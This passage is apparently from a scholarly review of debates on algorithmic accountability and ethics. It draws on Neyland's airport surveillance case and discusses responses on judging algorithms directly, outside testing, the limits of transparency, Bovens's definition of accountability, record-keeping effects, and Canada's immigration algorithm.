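Neyland presented an early version of his argument at Governing Algorithms, a conference at New York University's law school on 16 and 17 May 2013. According to the school, each main speaker responded in writing to a "provocation piece" on algorithms, and two other scholars then replied. The programme from Barocas and colleagues lists Neyland's talk as "Bearing Accountable Witness to the Ethical Algorithm". The published title adds a hyphen and the word "system", which suits an argument about account-ability and algorithms that never operate alone.

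Neyland's respondents, Mike Ananny and Karrie Karahalios, both later published their own answers, Ananny's in the same special issue as Neyland's article. In the *Special Issue Introduction*, Malte Ziewitz, one of the conference's organisers, describes an "algorithmic drama" in recent writing, much like Neyland's "compelling drama", and asks what an algorithm is. Researchers who share this suspicion of grand claims still have to decide whether to study the rule itself, the software's outputs, the people who build it, or the arrangements for questioning them.

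### Judging the algorithm on its own

Sandvig, Hamilton, Karahalios and Langbort (2016), in *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist*, argue for examining the algorithm itself. They say their article began as a response to Neyland at a conference. They count him among researchers who warn against studying algorithms in themselves because this ignores the people and organisations around them. They think this warning has left actual algorithms largely unexamined, although many are printed in textbooks and programmers can read them.

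They define "algorithm" narrowly, following a distinction that the computer scientist Donald Knuth drew in 1966. For Knuth, an algorithm is an abstract method for computing something, and a program expresses that method in a particular programming language, so two programs can use the same algorithm.

Sandvig and colleagues open with a 2009 case in which a Hewlett-Packard webcam followed a white user's face but not a Black user's. The camera probably looked for a pattern of light and dark patches around the eyes, cheekbones and nose, which is harder to find on dark skin. Other published methods look for the edge between a body and its background, so skin colour matters less. They conclude that choosing between methods for the same job can be an ethical decision, even if nobody intends harm.

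They then imagine a surveillance system for airports and stations, similar to the one Neyland studied, and consider three ways in which race might enter it:

- The software picks out people by skin colour, using fixed numbers. One published detector from 1996 accepts pixels within set ranges of hue and saturation. Its first formula leaned too heavily towards light skin, and its designers had to adjust it.
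- The software learns from past decisions. If operators have mostly picked out people of one race, it may learn to do the same without any rule that mentions race.
- The software records race but leaves another program or the operator to decide whether to use it. Sandvig and colleagues see less potential for harm here.

Sandvig and colleagues test these cases against three kinds of ethics. Virtues fit algorithms poorly because a virtuous person has intentions and knows when a rule should bend, although computer scientists call some algorithms "greedy" or "fair". Consequences are the easiest basis for judgement, but the same skin detector might produce racist results in Finland's light and not in Singapore's. Norms, such as a ban on any use of race in surveillance whatever the results, are the least developed option. Sandvig and colleagues don't endorse that ban, but they think some rules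 of this kind could guide designers.

Route reconstruction, the component that traced where a flagged person had come from and gone to, supports their case. They describe two methods that companies used in the late 1990s to choose online advertisements. One needed huge databases about identifiable people, while the other needed only a web browser's search history, so the first carried more risk to privacy wherever a company used it. Route reconstruction likewise needs records of how people move through a building, which anyone could have predicted for any airport by reading the method, without three years of ethnography.

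The 2,654 luggage alerts count against them, because someone reading the luggage rule would have no reason to expect so many. An expert who also read the standard "Codebook" algorithm used to find objects might have warned that glare would cause trouble, but could not have predicted how much SkyPort's floor would cause. Sandvig and colleagues concede the general point in their comparison of Finland and Singapore.

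They also interpret Neyland's insistence on context as "a call for a consequentialist ethics of algorithms". This reading is doubtful because Neyland explicitly rejected consequentialism. He also examined the rules themselves, as his work with Möllers on the luggage rule shows.

Neyland's board never settled when an algorithm that programmers keep changing becomes a new one, and Knuth's distinction would have helped. By that distinction, the programmers could adjust settings or rewrite code and still keep the project's promise to use existing algorithms, as long as they didn't change the steps of the method. The distinction also weakens Neyland's worry that any fixed account of a system soon goes out of date. A judgement about a published method remains true of that method, so an assessor only has to check whether the system still uses it.

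Sandvig and colleagues point out that a standard method, such as one for detecting faces, can sit so deep inside other software that the engineers don't know they are using it. This is a further limitation of ethnography, because an ethnographer who learns about a system from its engineers could easily miss the method too.

### Whether design decisions settle the matter

Some philosophers had already argued that designers build value judgements into algorithms. In *Is There an Ethics of Algorithms?* (2010), Felicitas Kraemer, Kees van Overveld and Martin Peterson used the example of software that classifies cells in medical images. A designer who sets a low threshold for calling a cell diseased will miss fewer sick patients but alarm more healthy ones, so the choice of threshold depends on which mistake the designer thinks is worse.

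In *Ethical algorithms*, Anderson and Sharrock (2013) warned against assuming that design decisions determine an algorithm's ethics. They called the debate "an extensive muddle" in the paper's full title. Ziewitz recommended the paper, along with Kraemer and colleagues' article, in a 2016 post to the AoIR mailing list for internet researchers. Sharrock had also co-written the work on competence in organisations that Neyland uses.

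Neyland's case partly supports both positions. Whoever set the thresholds in the luggage rule decided who would look suspicious. But the designers' choice of text alerts did not alone determine how much privacy passengers would get, which also depended on how many false alerts the software produced.

### Testing from outside

Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies journalism, takes the perspective of someone without access to an algorithm's designers. In 2015 he described "algorithmic accountability reporting", in which journalists investigate algorithms to find their mistakes and biases. His examples include reverse engineering, which means working out how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs. For instance, a reporter who suspects an online shop of price discrimination can request the same product from different places and compare the prices.

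This approach works only if the investigator can see the outputs. A passenger at SkyPort could have supplied an input by leaving a bag on the floor, but the alert would have appeared only on an operator's screen. The method would have worked very well for someone with access to that screen. The test that produced 2,654 alerts was a comparison of inputs and outputs, and nobody had to read any code to see that it had gone badly. An inspector who could choose the day and see the list of alerts could have found the problem without relying on the computer scientists' help or their selected footage.

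Ethnographers have objected to outside testing. Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who argues that auditors treat the inside of an algorithm as unknowable and so help to keep it secret. Seaver grants that they are responding to secrecy that others created. His objection is a fair warning against giving up on access, but it is no reason to avoid outside tests. An ethics board at SkyPort would have needed both the count of alerts, which revealed the failure, and people inside the project, who could explain the glare and the staging.

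Ananny and Kate Crawford, another respondent at the 2013 conference, doubted that seeing inside a system is enough to hold it accountable. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) they listed ten limits of transparency. For example, people may look at a system without understanding it, or understand it but have no power to change anything, and the system may change after they have looked at it. They argued that accountability requires understanding how people and machines work together, which can't be learned from any single component.

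This comes close to Neyland's position and supports his choice to follow the project over time. It also raises a problem his method does not solve. A more detailed deletion log, for example, would not have given the ethics board the power to stop the system.

### Who can demand an answer

Some researchers begin with that problem of power. They use a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who was writing about public bodies in the European Union. He defines it as a relation between an "actor", who must explain and justify their conduct and may face consequences, and a "forum", which can "pose questions and pass judgement".

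Maranke Wieringa used this definition in a 2020 review of research on algorithmic accountability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues report the view from this work that transparency is necessary for accountability but does not amount to it. They read Bovens as asking who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

Neyland's arrangement meets part of Bovens's definition. The project partners were the actor, and the ethics board was a forum that could question them. But the board did not deliver an agreed verdict, and Neyland doesn't report any penalty the partners would have faced for a bad answer. His own definition of accountability, being open to question, requires neither, so it is easier to satisfy than Bovens's and less useful to a passenger with a complaint.

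Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, think that even Bovens's definition requires too little. They see a "grammatical illusion" in the phrase "algorithmic accountability" because it makes accountability sound like a feature an algorithm could have. In their view, the term has little meaning unless affected people have a formal way to demand changes. They also expect a forum to drift towards the priorities of the companies it oversees, especially when those companies assess themselves. They would therefore make the forum answerable to the public, usually through the courts.

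Neyland's board was vulnerable to this kind of drift because it depended on him for information. Its questions were public, but Neyland describes no procedure for a passenger to challenge the board for failing to ask about false alerts. The remedy Metcalf and colleagues propose has its own difficulty. They write mainly about American courts, which they acknowledge often don't recognise harms caused by software.

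Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, agrees that the debate has concentrated too much on opaque algorithms, but treats accountability as a social practice that can develop gradually. People may demand an explanation before anyone accepts that they are entitled to one, and the demand can help to establish the entitlement. This view is more generous to a board like Neyland's, because even a weak board could be useful if its questions led people on later projects to expect similar ones. However, Johnson counts sanctions as part of the fully developed practice, and Neyland's article gives no evidence that his board started such a practice.

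### What record-keeping does to an organisation

Neyland's proposal depends on people and machines producing records that a board can question. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) studied how keeping such records affects organisations. They use "accountability capture" to mean both the way an organisation rearranges its work to record it for accountability purposes and the side effects of doing so. The idea comes from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that people have to reorganise an activity before computers can track it.

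They recruited 400 people with experience in software development through Prolific, an online survey platform, and selected 100 who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less. Of the 100:

- 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system.
- 58 said record-keeping had changed the organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive.
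- 47 said the organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance.
- 31 said it kept records to comply with laws or regulations.
- 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

One respondent described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

These figures show that such effects occur, but they don't reliably measure how common the effects are. The sample was small and not random, and respondents reported on their own workplaces. Someone who manages a record-keeping system may also be more likely to call its effects positive than someone whose work it records.

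The study nevertheless suggests two problems for Neyland's proposal. First, people who expect questions may arrange what the questioner sees, as the computer scientists did when they chose favourable footage for demonstrations. Second, if the system stored operators' tags under their names, managers could use the tags to compare staff. Neyland mentions trade union concerns without explaining them, so it is unclear whether anyone raised this one. A board that asks for fuller records should also check who else could use them.

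### Published answers and applicants' questions

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares official documents about a Canadian immigration system with what applicants wrote online. Canada's immigration department has published far more about this system than most passengers will ever learn about an airport's cameras. The system sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers make every refusal and the final decision on each application.

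The main document is an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that the Canadian government requires for such systems. It contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, but only nine of the risk questions ask for a long written explanation. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". A separate peer review praised the department's model, a decision tree, for its transparency. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

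Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software sorted the posts into 42 groups by topic, and the researchers closely read the three groups specifically about temporary visas, which contained roughly 160 posts, or about 5% of the total. Applicants were trying to work out how much money they needed to show, whether their nationality mattered and how long they would wait. According to one post, Canada refused a traveller a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, although he had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it.

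The researchers identify three gaps between the documents and these experiences. Officials could inspect the decision logic, while applicants had to guess at it. The documents described uniform rules, but applicants thought their nationality and place of application affected their treatment. The assessment also gave little weight to waiting, even when a delay meant someone's parents might miss the birth of a grandchild.

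The study is better evidence about the visa process as a whole than about the algorithm. Applicants rarely mentioned algorithms, and the posts don't show how the software sorted anyone's application. Officers make all the refusals, so their standard letters may cause much of the confusion about refusals. People who post on Reddit may also have had more trouble than most applicants.

Neither this study nor Chappidi and colleagues' survey cites Neyland, so both are independent evidence about his proposal. The Canadian case supports his view that publishing a description of a system doesn't make it accountable. It also suggests that he studied too few people. He observed how designers and operators made sense of passengers, but the people affected also try to make sense of the system, and their questions can differ from experts' questions. The visa applicants at least knew that they were waiting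 for a decision or that an officer had refused them, whereas a passenger whom SkyPort's software mistook for a suitcase would probably never have found out.
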